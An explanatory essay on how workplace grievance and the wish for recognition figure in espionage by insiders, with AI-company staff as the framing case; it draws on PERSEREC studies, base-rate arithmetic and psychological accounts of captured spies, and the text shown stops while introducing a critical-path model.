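# Grievance and the wish for recognition as ways to recruit AI company staff as spies

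## What does it mean to recruit someone through ego or grievance?

Intelligence services recruit some secret sources through ego or grievance. They find someone who feels undervalued or wronged, usually at work, and offer the respect, sympathy or chance of revenge that the person is missing. Cold War services used this method on diplomats, soldiers and each other's officers. Private companies whose products matter to governments, including those that build advanced AI systems, also have reason to know about it.

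Staff at AI companies can access several things a foreign intelligence service would want. One is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Others are unpublished training methods, designs for chips and data centres, and the company's plans. Little of this is bulky. In *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016), ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, warned organisations that a thief can send a life's work on a design or a piece of software out of the country in a few minutes.

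### Insiders, handlers and agents

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets. Nearly every employee is one, so the term does not imply wrongdoing. The FBI points out in *The Insider Threat*, a brochure for company managers, that a thief with legitimate access is harder to detect than an outsider and can do more damage.

A handler is the intelligence officer, or go-between, who cultivates a source and then manages him or her. An agent is the source: a person who secretly passes information to a handler. Films have muddled this by giving the name "secret agent" to the professional. In the trade the professional is an officer, and the agent is the outsider whom the officer persuades to take the risk. (The AI systems that engineers call agents have nothing to do with it.)

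Officers call the whole process the recruitment cycle. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), Randy Burkett's article for the CIA's journal, divides it into six stages. In spotting, the service looks for people who might have access to the information it wants. In assessing, it finds out what access they actually have and what they want or fear. Developing means building a relationship, which may look to the other person like friendship or ordinary business. Recruiting is the moment when the person agrees to supply secrets. In handling, the officer trains the agent, sets tasks and collects the results. Finally, the officer passes the agent on to a colleague or ends the contact.

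This scheme assumes that the service makes the first move, as Petkus (2010) notes in *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations*, but often the spy volunteers. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), which Katherine Herbig wrote for PERSEREC, a US defence department research centre, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Of those who began after 1990, about 60 per cent had volunteered. *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a glossary edited by the retired US Army colonel Mark Reagan, lists disgruntlement as a common motive among volunteers. "Recruiting someone through grievance" can therefore mean that an officer notices an unhappy employee and exploits the unhappiness, or that an employee who is already angry approaches the service and the officer has to keep him or her supplying secrets.

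### What the E in MICE covers

The traditional list of motives for spying is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Its origin is uncertain. Petkus cites Leo Carl, the compiler of a dictionary of intelligence terms, who attributed the list to the KGB, the Soviet security service. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, credits the CIA.

Ego is a vaguer idea than money or coercion, and writers have used it to cover many motives. Petkus includes a sense of being underappreciated. Burkett adds revenge, and his examples are a disgruntled diplomat, a military officer passed over by superiors because he "would not 'play politics'", an intelligence officer sidelined for drinking and a policeman who has to moonlight as a security guard. These people are hardly vain, and the policeman's problem is his pay. Burkett thinks MICE has outlived its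 usefulness and proposes replacing it with RASCLS, six principles of influence borrowed from social psychology.

The categories fit so loosely that Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for Britain and the United States in the early 1960s, can defensibly be placed under three of them. Burkett files him under ideology. Petkus suspects that the ideology covered an offended ego, because his father's commission in the White Army, the losing side in the Russian civil war, had blocked Penkovsky's career. Penkovsky also asked his handlers for a general's commission in the US Army and for a photograph of himself in American uniform. Payne and Mienie (2023), in *RASCLS vs. Ransomware*, teach a version of the list called MICE+G, in which the G stands for grievance, and they put Penkovsky under grievance because he believed that his superiors had unfairly denied him a promotion.

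Ego covers at least three different wishes. Herbig, who had to assign motives to real cases, codes them separately.

Herbig defines the recognition motive as a desire "to be recognized and rewarded for one's accomplishments or talents". The reward may be public, such as an award, a promotion or a better job, or it may be the private satisfaction of acting as expert or adviser to someone powerful or admired. She prefers "recognition" to "ego" because it is more specific, and by it she mostly means ambition, the wish to advance or to make more of a mark in the world.

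Herbig defines disgruntlement as feelings of betrayal, disappointment or resentment at one's treatment, usually in a job. In *Cold War Spies*, a study of 139 Americans charged with spying, Taylor and Snow (1997) define it as personal dissatisfaction that stems from "feelings of being overlooked, overworked, and under-appreciated". One of their cases is Edwin Moore, a former CIA employee who was unhappy that the agency had not promoted him. He collected ten boxes of classified documents and tried to sell them to Soviet diplomats.

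Herbig describes ingratiation as an effort to get into the good graces of a particular person, who may be a relative, a friend or the handler. Taylor and Snow focus on love and friendship, where a person betrays information to meet the obligations of a relationship or to impress someone whose approval they want. Their example is Richard Miller, an FBI counterintelligence agent in Los Angeles who in 1984 began an affair with a woman who told him she was a KGB major. Miller claimed that he had been cultivating her for the Bureau, but the courts convicted him of espionage.

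One way to tell the three apart is to ask what would have satisfied the person. Someone who wants recognition might have been content with a promotion or a colleague's sincere admiration. A disgruntled person wants the wrong put right or, failing that, wants the employer to suffer for it, and may not care whether the handler thinks he is brilliant. Someone trying to please a lover or a friend may have wanted nothing that the employer could give.

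Ego and grievance overlap in practice, and so do their definitions. Taylor and Snow classify the "under-appreciated" employee as disgruntled. Reagan's glossary puts an almost identical employee, "overworked and underappreciated", under recognition, where espionage gives the person a bond with a handler whose approval he or she then seeks (which is already close to ingratiation). Taylor and Snow also count people who sold secrets because they resented low pay as disgruntled rather than greedy. Two careful coders with the same file could easily disagree, so any count of motives depends on who defined the categories. Adding a G to MICE improves it by separating grievance from ego, but the ambitious and the eager-to-please are still grouped together under ego.

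Both definitions of disgruntlement concern how an organisation has treated a person, so neither covers disagreement. A researcher may believe for years that her company's safety policy is reckless without feeling wronged. If her managers mock her for that belief or exclude her from meetings, she may also develop a grievance, but it would come from how they treated her, not from the disagreement itself.

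### One researcher, several courses

A grievance also doesn't determine what a person does about it. Ruth, a hypothetical researcher at an American AI company, finds a change to the training procedure that makes the company's next model noticeably cheaper to train. The internal report has her manager's name at the top and hers only in the acknowledgements.

Ruth can complain to the manager, the manager's manager or the personnel department and ask them to correct the report. She can also resign and, if her contract allows it, use her skills at a competitor, as long as she doesn't take any files. All this is lawful, and most such grievances end this way. The FBI lists anger, a lack of recognition and wounded self-esteem among the things that may make spying more likely, but adds that many people show some of these signs and most of them never commit a crime.

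Suppose that during the dispute Ruth discovers that the company has given a regulator false test results. If she reports this to the regulator, she is a whistleblower, a person who reports suspected wrongdoing to someone entitled to act on it, or to the public on matters of public interest. Reporting only the lost credit would rarely qualify, because regulators can seldom act on that kind of wrong. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability under trade-secret law. Ruth can use this immunity even if she dislikes her employer. Protection for going straight to the public is more limited. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive, for instance, extends it mainly to people whose earlier reports led to no action, or who are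 exposing an imminent danger to the public.

Ruth might instead call a journalist. If she says only that her manager took the credit for her work, she has revealed no secret. If she sends the journalist the report itself, she has leaked it, which is not ordinarily espionage but probably breaches her confidentiality agreement. The company can then dismiss her and sue, and her legal risk is greater if the report contains trade secrets. A leak can also be whistleblowing if it gives the journalist evidence of serious wrongdoing, and the courts then have to decide how much protection she gets.

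Herbig does treat leaks as a type of espionage, but only leaks of official and almost always classified information, which US prosecutors have charged under the espionage statutes. Ruth would come close to that only if she leaked classified work her company did for the government. The psychology of leakers and spies may still be similar. Taylor and Snow see a parallel between the disgruntled spy and the disgruntled leaker, and cite a study of several unauthorised leaks in Washington that found the main motives were disgruntlement and revenge. But the study covered only a handful of political cases, and it does not show that an angry leaker is likely to become a spy.

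Ruth might instead copy the training code and take it to a rival company. In everyday speech this is also espionage, and *Language of Espionage*, the International Spy Museum's public glossary, includes spying on a competing company in its definition. Under American law it is theft of trade secrets. Herbig explains that a trade secret can be almost any scientific, technical or business information, including methods, processes and code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Ruth's training procedure would very likely meet both conditions if her company guards it. The FBI gives the example of Michael Mitchell, an engineer and salesman who became disgruntled and whose employer then dismissed him for poor performance. He signed statements that he had returned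 all proprietary information, but he had kept numerous computer files. He then became a consultant for a Korean competitor and gave it his old employer's secrets. In 2010 a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay the company more than $187,000.

Ruth's last option is to give the code to a foreign state. Her grievance and the files are the same, but the offence is now economic espionage. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 has one section for thefts that the thief knows or intends will benefit a foreign nation, and another for thefts that injure the owner. Prosecutors may also be able to use export-control law or the law against acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and neither requires the information to be classified. This matters for AI companies because their secrets mostly belong to them, not to the government. The theft of a commercial model would not usually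 count as what Herbig calls classic espionage, which is passing a government's own political or military secrets to another government.

It can be hard to tell whether a rival company or a state is doing the recruiting, because a state's handler can pose as a businessman. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, was thinking of retiring into a well-paid consulting job when he met Tai-Shen Kuo in 2006. Kuo said he was setting up a defence consulting firm in Taiwan and would need partners. He took Bergersen to restaurants and to Las Vegas, where he paid for the gambling, and asked first for unclassified reports and later for classified ones. Bergersen believed the material was going to Taiwan, but it went to China. Herbig ranks money first among his motives, followed by the wish to please a generous friend and, perhaps as important, the recognition and career boost that the partnership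 promised. Bergersen pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 57 months in prison.

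## How often does grievance lie behind espionage, and how well does it predict it?

In recent cases, most spies have had more than one motive. Gregg Bergersen, for example, wanted money, a friend's goodwill and a better career. Estimates of how often grievance lies behind espionage therefore depend heavily on whether they count only each spy's main motive or all of them. Among the 209 Americans in Herbig's study, disgruntlement was the main motive for 27, about one in eight, but played some part for 59, more than one in four.

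Both figures describe people who spied, but an employer would rather know how likely a disgruntled employee is to become a spy. Working that out from spies' motives also requires estimates of how many employees are disgruntled and how many spy. On any plausible estimate, almost no disgruntled employees become spies.

### Two ways to count the same spies

Herbig used a database that PERSEREC researchers had kept for 30 years. They compiled it from newspapers, magazines, biographies and other people's case histories, and several people coded the cases using a detailed codebook. They included people convicted of espionage or a related offence, as well as people against whom the evidence was clear but who had defected, killed themselves before trial, received immunity or bargained the charge down.

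Herbig divides the 209 spies into three groups by when they began spying, which may be decades before their arrest. The coders recorded every motive they could find for each person and ranked them where the evidence allowed. A strong motive is a spy's only or primary motive, so each spy has exactly one. Herbig also counts motives of any strength, and in that count the same person can appear in several rows.

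In each cell of the table below, the first number covers the people for whom the motive was strong, and the second covers everyone for whom it played any part. "Divided loyalties" means a commitment to another country or cause that the person put before the United States.

| Motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 / 41 | 47 / 58 | 25 / 37 |
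| Divided loyalties | 15 / 17 | 13 / 18 | 24 / 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 / 17 | 5 / 22 | 10 / 20 |
| Ingratiation | 5 / 6 | 7 / 12 | 7 / 22 |
| Recognition | 0 / 2 | 1 / 7 | 1 / 18 |
| Coercion | 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Thrills | 1 / 10 | 1 / 10 | 0 / 5 |

Disgruntlement was a strong motive for 18 per cent of people in the first group, 7 per cent in the second and 15 per cent in the third. The share for whom it was a motive of any strength hardly changed, at 25, 30 and 30 per cent. Most of the difference between the two counts comes from the 1980s. Of the 22 disgruntled spies who began in that decade, 17 had another motive that the coders judged stronger, and money was the strong motive for nearly two thirds of that group. Herbig finds only 11 people in the whole period who spied out of grievance alone.

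The wish for recognition was the strong motive for only two of 209 people. As a contributing motive, it rose from 3 per cent of people in the first group to 9 per cent in the second and 27 per cent in the third.

Percentages from this study are easy to misread because Herbig gives motives of any strength as shares of all the motives recorded, not of people. For the 67 people since 1990, the coders recorded 134 motives. Disgruntlement was a motive for 20 people, which is 30 per cent of the people but 15 per cent of the motives. Recognition was a motive for 27 per cent of the people and makes up 13 per cent of the motives. By coincidence, disgruntlement was also a strong motive for 15 per cent of the people, so a reader who sees "15 per cent" quoted elsewhere can't tell which figure it is.

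Between 30 and 57 per cent of recent spies were moved by ego or grievance. The separate figures of 30 and 27 per cent can't simply be added, because some people had both motives and the totals don't show how many. If every spy who wanted recognition was also disgruntled, the combined figure would be 20 people, and if none was, it would be 38. Either share is large enough to take the E in MICE seriously, though something else mattered more to most of these people.

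The rise in recognition may be partly an effect of the coding. The coders recorded about 1.5 motives per person in the first group and 2.0 in the third, and the number of people with only one recorded motive halved, from 44 to 22. Recent spies may really have had more motives, or the coders may have found more because they had more to read about each person. The higher count can't explain the whole increase, since recognition also grew as a share of all motives, from 2 to 13 per cent, but it means the 3 and 27 per cent figures may not be directly comparable.

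The third group also contains different kinds of offender. About 95 per cent of the first two groups had committed classic espionage, compared with 78 per cent of the third, because prosecutors had begun to treat leaks, export-control violations, economic espionage and unregistered work for foreign governments more like spying. The remaining 15 or so people in the third group are of a kind that hardly appears in the earlier groups, and there are enough of them to change a count of 18 or 20 considerably. Including them spoils the comparison over time, but it is partly an advantage for an AI company, because a thief of trade secrets is a better guide to its problem than a Navy clerk who sold codes in 1970.

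### Why other counts come out differently

Taylor and Snow found much less grievance than Herbig did. They gave each of their 139 spies one primary motive: money in 55.4 per cent of cases, ideology in 23.7, ingratiation in 5.8 and disgruntlement in 2.9 (four people), with miscellaneous motives making up the rest. Herbig's first two groups cover much the same period and must include many of the same spies, yet she found that disgruntlement was a strong motive for 17 of those 142 people, or 12 per cent, about four times Taylor and Snow's figure.

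The most likely explanation is that the two teams categorized spies with mixed motives differently. William Kampiles, for example, joined the CIA in 1977 and hoped to become a handler. When the agency did not select him, he stole a classified document, flew to Greece and sold it to the Soviet embassy. He planned to let the KGB hire him, then confess to the CIA to prove he had the skills for the job. He was a passed-over employee who wanted his employer to notice his talent, but Taylor and Snow discuss him under fantasy, as a man in love with the idea of being a spy. In *Why Spy Now?*, a study of the psychology of spies published by the CIA's journal, Ursula Wilder (2017) quotes Kampiles as saying that bitterness about the job might have been part of it, but that "when I look back it's not really all that clear."

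Jeffrey Carney, a US Air Force linguist who spied for East Germany in the 1980s, is a harder case. Taylor and Snow classed his motive as ideological because of his anti-American feelings. In Wilder's account, he was furious that the Air Force had withdrawn his certification as a language instructor, which he blamed on his supervisors' ill will, and he later compared carrying secrets out to slapping those supervisors in the face. Both descriptions could be true. The decisions on Kampiles and Carney are debatable, and if Taylor and Snow had counted both men as disgruntled, their total would have risen by half, from four to six.

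Taylor and Snow remark that disgruntlement is more common if it includes people who were merely less than happy. Money, by contrast, is easy to see in a file. They also report that intelligence officers learn to introduce money as early as possible, because a payment and a signed receipt make the relationship resemble a contract. A spy who began out of anger may therefore leave a record of payments, and a researcher who codes motives from that record alone may reasonably conclude that he did it for the money.

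Motives can also change. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) describes a man who first wanted revenge, got it and then carried on for the money. This later PERSEREC study covers 83 people who took material from the US Defense Department without permission, whatever its classification. All were arrested after November 1985 and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. Two researchers coded each case independently, and a third settled the remaining disagreements.

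Jaros and colleagues found at least one motive for 79 of the 83 people. Money motivated 40 of them, ideology 25, revenge 13, the hope of a better career 13, and the desire for thrills or fame 11. Revenge therefore played a part in about 16 per cent of cases, roughly half the share that Herbig finds for disgruntlement since 1990. The definition probably accounts for much of the gap, because Jaros and colleagues define revenge as a desire to get even, and a person can feel badly treated for years without wanting that. They also found that in 20 cases (24 per cent) an event at work, such as a demotion, a revoked clearance or a refusal of leave, had helped the person decide to spy.

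The second team started again with a new codebook and a broader definition of the offence, and also found that grievance was a substantial minority motive, well behind money. This agreement is of some use, but it isn't independent support for Herbig, because the two databases come from the same research centre and include many of the same spies.

*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier PERSEREC study, analysed 150 spies, almost equally divided between civilians and members of the armed forces. Of those who gave a single motive, three quarters of the military spies claimed to have spied for money, but only a quarter of the civilians did. The civilian figure is more relevant to private companies, because badly paid young servicemen, who are not much like machine-learning engineers, account for much of the predominance of money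 in the Cold War counts. Among volunteers with a single motive, nearly a fifth said they had acted from disgruntlement.

People who work alongside spies tend to rate grievance as a more common motive than counts of cases suggest. After the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had sold secrets to Moscow for nine years, the CIA surveyed 1,790 randomly chosen employees about security and counterintelligence. Wilder reports that they ranked emotional troubles first among the causes of espionage: instability connected with ambition, anger that turns into a need for revenge, feeling unrecognised and unrewarded, and loneliness. Drug abuse, illicit sex and similar behaviour came second. Debt was in the third group, along with stress at work and depression.

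The survey is evidence of what CIA staff believed, and very few of them can have known a spy's reasons at first hand. Still, it's odd that they ranked debt so low just after the Ames case, since Ames said he spied for money. The employees may have been thinking about what makes a colleague open to recruitment, while the coders were recording what the colleague eventually gained from spying. Or the employees may have been describing their own workplace, where many people felt unrecognised and hardly anyone spied.

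### Revenge is far more common among saboteurs

Anger at an employer looks much more important in studies of sabotage. In 2005 the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a study of 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which an insider set out to damage an organisation or a person through the organisation's computer systems. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 per cent of cases, while only 12 per cent of the insiders wanted respect or acknowledgement. In 85 per cent of cases the insider held a grievance before the incident, and nearly all of those grievances were about work. In 57 per cent, other people had noticed that the insider was disgruntled.

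The incidents tended to follow a specific event, most often the loss of a job. More than half of the saboteurs had already left the organisation, some with working passwords. One company discovered that its graphic artist was good with computers and had him build its website. Some months later it reprimanded him for absenteeism, and the president told him he would be suspended. The same day he logged in remotely, deleted information and put his own text and pictures on the site. He later told the police he had been angry about the suspension.

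The researchers behind the 84 per cent figure included only incidents whose main aim was harm, and a person who wants to harm an employer is usually angry with it. Comparing their figure with Herbig's 30 per cent therefore doesn't show that aggrieved technical staff are more dangerous than aggrieved officials. The security writer Bruce Schneier made this objection in *Insider Threats* when the study came out. It concentrated on attacks against information systems and left out attacks that use those systems to enrich the attacker, such as embezzlement, so he thought revenge was bound to be the most common motive. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, a guide from the British government's advisers on protecting infrastructure, lists sabotage as only one kind of misuse, beside fraud, the removal of sensitive information, illegal look-ups and help for outside hackers.

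CERT's own later figures support Schneier. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) draws on about 1,100 insiders in CERT's collection who had committed fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property or other misuse. Only 51 of them, or 4.6 per cent, showed signs of disgruntlement, and two thirds of those (34) were saboteurs. The total may be low partly because the records omit some grievances, since a court trying a fraud case has little reason to ask whether the accused was disgruntled.

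The difference between saboteurs and spies may arise because sabotage is more satisfying as revenge. It gives an angry person what he wants at once, and the employer is certain to notice. A spy needs a buyer and must pretend for a long time that nothing has happened, and if he succeeds, the employer never finds out. An aggrieved employee who does turn to espionage probably wants something else as well, which fits Herbig's finding that grievance usually comes mixed with other motives.

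An AI company therefore has reason to think about damage as well as theft when it dismisses an engineer on bad terms. But the 84 per cent figure doesn't show that a dismissed engineer is likely to do either, because it is a share of saboteurs and leaves out everyone who lost a job, was furious and did nothing.

### What the case files leave out

All the espionage counts include only spies who were caught and publicly named. Herbig and Wiskoff say that nobody can know how many others the authorities have identified in secret, declined to prosecute or never found. The government's classified records contain more cases than the public database.

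This matters because the missing spies may well differ from the known ones. Of Herbig and Wiskoff's 150 spies, 39 failed at the first attempt because the authorities intercepted them before they could pass anything on. All but one of the Americans whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited succeeded in delivering information, so nearly all of the 39 had volunteered or had followed a friend or relative into spying. In the later sample of 83, Jaros and colleagues found that 28 had at some point dealt with an undercover agent or informant.

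Taylor and Snow use Daniel Richardson to illustrate disgruntlement. The Army demoted him in 1987 from tank instructor to tool-room manager because he was always late. Soon afterwards he telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell defence information. The FBI intercepted the call, and he handed over a training manual and some tank circuitry to agents posing as the KGB. Angry people who phone an embassy are among the easiest spies to catch, so public files may contain too many of them and too few spies whom a patient handler chose and trained. AI companies have more to fear from spies recruited by a handler, and the counts are least informative about them.

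Wilder answers part of this objection. Many captured spies told investigators they had been sure they would escape because they thought they were more skilful than those who had been caught. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer, began spying for Russia after Ames was arrested, convinced that he would do it better. Spies who are still free may simply have been luckier so far than those in prison, but the captured spies' confidence doesn't show that the two groups had the same motives.

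The record also depends on which cases the authorities chose to prosecute. Herbig and Wiskoff explain that most of the cases that came to court between 1950 and 1975 involved members of the armed forces or civilians who worked for them. Policy changed in the mid-to-late 1970s, and partly as a result, the number of public cases tripled in the 1980s. Some of the differences between Herbig's three groups may reflect prosecutors' decisions.

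Spies' own accounts of their motives can also be unreliable. Herbig prefers evidence from the time of the crime, because people who have been caught tend to see their past intentions generously, but for some spies only the later account exists. Grievance is an attractive motive to claim because it shifts some of the blame to the employer, and a man who sold secrets to pay for a car may sincerely come to remember that his bosses drove him to it. Such accounts would inflate the number of cases attributed to disgruntlement, while payments recorded in case files would inflate the number attributed to money. Nobody knows which error is larger, and Herbig calls the ranking of motives a subjective judgement.

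These studies' most serious weakness for prediction is that they have no comparison group. PERSEREC's researchers examined spies but not a matching set of colleagues with the same jobs and clearances who never spied. If 30 per cent of both groups were disgruntled, disgruntlement would not help an employer predict who would spy.

### What grievance tells an employer about one employee

In an invented example, an AI company has 5,000 staff, of whom 1,000 are disgruntled. Two of the 5,000 are recruited insiders, who secretly pass the company's work to a foreign service.

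Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are disgruntled and two have been recruited as spies. The chance that a randomly chosen employee is a spy, known as the base rate, is 2 in 5,000, or 0.04 per cent. Grievance would predict espionage best in this company if both spies were disgruntled. Even then, 998 of the 1,000 disgruntled employees would be innocent, and the chance that any one of them is a spy would be 0.2 per cent, or 1 in 500. That is five times the base rate but still very small.

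Suppose instead that recruited insiders are disgruntled at the rate Herbig's recent group suggests, 30 per cent. The rule for turning the probability round, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

chance that a disgruntled employee is recruited = (share of recruited insiders who are disgruntled × base rate) ÷ share of all staff who are disgruntled

With these numbers, the probability is 0.30 × 0.0004 ÷ 0.20 = 0.0006. Disgruntlement raises it from 4 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

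| Share of recruited insiders who are disgruntled | Chance for each of the 1,000 disgruntled staff | Chance for each of the other 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 0 |
| 30 per cent | 0.06 per cent | 0.035 per cent |
| 20 per cent, the same as all staff | 0.04 per cent | 0.04 per cent |

The 30 per cent row probably understates how well grievance predicts espionage, because Herbig's figure covers only spies for whom disgruntlement was a motive. Others may have been just as unhappy at work but spied for another reason, and a manager would have seen the same unhappiness in them. The true share of spies who were disgruntled is therefore likely to be higher than 30 per cent, which puts the chance that a disgruntled employee at this company is a spy somewhere between 0.06 and 0.2 per cent. A manager who suspects a disgruntled employee of spying would then be wrong at least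 499 times out of 500.

The result also depends on how many staff are disgruntled. If half were, perhaps after a bad reorganisation, and the 30 per cent figure held, a disgruntled employee would be less likely than a contented one to be a recruited insider. The wish for recognition has the same weakness as a predictor. It played a part for 27 per cent of recent spies, but at least that share of AI researchers probably want recognition for their work.

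A company that watched only disgruntled staff would also miss most recruited insiders. In the 30 per cent case, an average of 1.4 of the two recruited insiders would be among the 4,000 staff it was not watching.

Two recruited insiders in 5,000 is a high rate by the standard of known cases. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. At that rate, 20 companies of this size would have one spy between them on average. Wilder notes that even in the exceptional years of 1984 and 1985, the FBI and other agencies caught a total of 20 American spies, out of millions of people with top-secret access. The rate at AI companies could well be higher, because many of them do less vetting than a government and hold things that several governments want, though nobody has a reliable estimate. It would have to be hundreds or thousands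 of times higher before disgruntlement became a sensible reason to suspect a particular person.

Wilder calls this the problem of false positives, the innocent people whom a warning sign flags. Even a much better sign could still flag mostly innocent people. Suppose the same company had a test that flagged 90 per cent of recruited insiders and only 5 per cent of everyone else, which is far better than anything in these studies. It would flag about 250 innocent people to find the two, and fewer than 1 in 100 of those flagged would be guilty. The 250 would have good reason to feel wronged, and monitoring them more closely could easily create new grievances.

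PERSEREC's researchers reached similar conclusions from real cases. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 per cent of known spies had shown at least one of the behaviours or conditions that the US government treats as a security concern when it grants clearances. They concluded that these factors cannot by themselves predict espionage, because espionage is so rare and so many people with clearances have them. Jaros and colleagues applied the same official list to their 83 cases and found that the items that fitted almost everyone were of little use as warnings. For example, 81 of the 83 had failed to follow the rules for protecting information, but by the time somebody has done that, the theft has usually begun.

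Grievance can still matter as a cause. If it contributes to three cases in ten, an employer that treats people better might prevent some of them without knowing which. But an employer can't identify a suspect from a grievance alone. Wilder says too few spies have been arrested to allow any meaningful statistical prediction of who in an organisation will become one. The American intelligence agencies have instead studied the psychology of individual spies in detail, and she looks in those studies for a combination of personality, personal crisis and opportunity.

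## How does a workplace grievance turn into betrayal?

Very few people who feel wronged at work betray their employer, and a grievance alone probably doesn't explain those who do. Psychologists and psychiatrists who have studied captured spies usually find that something else was also going wrong. They disagree about whether the main cause is the spy's personality, a private sense of failure or the employer's response to early signs of trouble. They have also had to infer causes after the fact, from people already in prison. The best evidence that unfair treatment causes disloyal behaviour comes from experiments on ordinary people, but those experiments studied only petty theft.

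### Personality, crisis and opportunity

Wilder thinks a self-interested spy needs three things: a personality with serious weaknesses, an acute personal crisis and an easy opportunity. She leaves out the few spies who seem to have acted for heroic or self-sacrificing reasons. Her account draws on case studies going back to the Second World War and on Project Slammer, a research programme that the American intelligence agencies began in 1983. Its researchers interviewed and psychologically evaluated more than 40 imprisoned spies.

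Narcissism is the weakness most closely related to grievance. Wilder describes narcissists as people with an inflated opinion of themselves and considerable underlying insecurity, who need constant admiration and react to mild criticism with hostility. If a colleague wins a promotion, a narcissist thinks the colleague has taken something that was rightfully his own. He can't see any fault in himself, so he blames other people and feels free to do whatever will put the matter right, which could include committing a crime. Someone with a more realistic view of himself may resent the lost promotion just as much, but he can also suspect that the other candidate was better. Many successful people have some narcissistic traits, which Wilder considers useful in sales, politics and intelligence work. These traits become dangerous when nothing else in the personality keeps them in check.

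The crisis may be obvious, like a divorce or a bankruptcy, or it may be invisible. Wilder's examples of invisible crises include years of silent rage over a slight and the humiliation of seeing peers consistently do better. Jim Nicholson's colleagues at the CIA saw that his career was going well, but he was privately ashamed that he had no savings and could not give his children a richer life. A person in this state tends to focus on the immediate problem and lose sight of long-term consequences, so spying can look like a way out.

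An opportunity to spy requires access to secrets and a buyer who seems safe. Edwin Moore resented missing a promotion, as did Oleg Penkovsky, according to Payne and Mienie. Each man offered secrets to the other side, so this pattern is not limited to one country or political system, but the outcome depended on how the buyer responded. The Soviets mistook the parcel Moore threw over their fence for a bomb and handed it to the American police, whereas the British and Americans ran Penkovsky as an agent for about 18 months.

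Jeffrey Carney, the Air Force linguist furious at losing his instructor certification, is an example of all three elements at once. Wilder describes a violent and neglected childhood. Carney had left school to support his mother and had paid for her divorce, but when he went home on leave in 1983 he found his father living there again. He was also coming to terms with being gay, which could have ended his military career. One night in West Berlin, every friend he asked to go out refused. He drank alone, thought about suicide and read an article about a Taiwanese pilot who had received money and a parade after defecting to China. He took a taxi to Checkpoint Charlie, walked across and told the East Germans he wanted to defect. They persuaded him to return to his base and spy for them.

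Carney's grievance against the Air Force was real, but it was one of several troubles. That night he wanted to leave, and spying was the East Germans' idea. It's quite possible he would have stayed in West Berlin if one friend had agreed to go for a drink.

### A private sense of failure

David Charney, a psychiatrist in Virginia, has a simpler explanation. In *True Psychology of the Insider Spy*, Charney (2010) concludes that the decision to spy comes from "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". Lawyers for three captured spies had brought him in as a consultant, and he could visit each man for up to two hours a week over a year. The three were Robert Hanssen and Earl Pitts of the FBI and Brian Regan, who had worked in Air Force intelligence. Charney also studied most of the other publicly reported American cases.

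*The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) describes ten stages in a spy's life, the first three of which lead up to recruitment. In the first, the sensitising stage, experiences leave the person vulnerable. In the second, stresses pile up. In the third, he reaches a crisis and resolves it by deciding to spy. The decision restores his sense of worth for a time, but later he tends to feel regretful, lonely and dependent on his handler. The remaining stages cover his active career, his arrest and his years of brooding in jail.

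On this theory, the size of the setback matters less than how it makes the person see himself. Charney, who estimates that about 95 per cent of spies are men, told CBS News' *Insider threat expert David Charney on why people spy* that a man's own view of his life and success is what counts. A well-paid researcher at a famous company could therefore feel like a failure because a former classmate had become better known. The theory also suggests why grievances can be so stubborn. An employee who believes his boss was unfair doesn't have to blame himself for the setback, and giving up the grievance might mean admitting that he had failed.

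Aldrich Ames's account fits this fairly well. Taylor and Snow use him as their typical example of a spy motivated by money, because he said he was under great financial pressure and had thought of "a scam to get money from the KGB". But he also said the money showed that he "was not a failure". If that is true, he wanted the money partly to prove his worth, and classifying him as a spy for money is correct but incomplete. However, he said these things after his arrest, when he may have found it easier to live with a story about failure than one about greed.

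Charney and Wilder disagree about how unusual spies are. According to NOIR4USA, a website devoted to Charney's proposals, he believes most spies were essentially normal and trustworthy people who made very poor choices in particular circumstances. In the site's *Stages of Spying*, he argues that the adversities behind those choices are more often bad luck than the person's own doing. Wilder considers a problematic personality essential. If Wilder is right, an aggrieved engineer with an ordinary personality is very unlikely to become a spy, however badly the company treats him, whereas Charney's view implies that enough bad luck could lead many people to spy.

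More cases may not settle this, since the two sides disagree even about the same man. Charney spent a year with Hanssen, while the government's psychological evaluation, which Wilder cites, found a mixture of psychopathic, narcissistic and dependent features in him. Charney was working for the defence, which made the spies willing to cooperate but also gave them a reason to present themselves sympathetically. The psychologists who find pathology already know that their subject lied to his colleagues for years and broke serious rules, and both are signs of the disorders they are looking for. To show that the disorder came first, they would need evidence from before the spying began. They have some for Carney and a few others, but it's hard to know how often similar evidence would turn up in the files of people who never spied.

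### The employer's part

The critical path, a model that Eric Shaw helped to develop over many years, includes the employer's behaviour as one of the causes. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), describe four elements that tend to accumulate in roughly this order:

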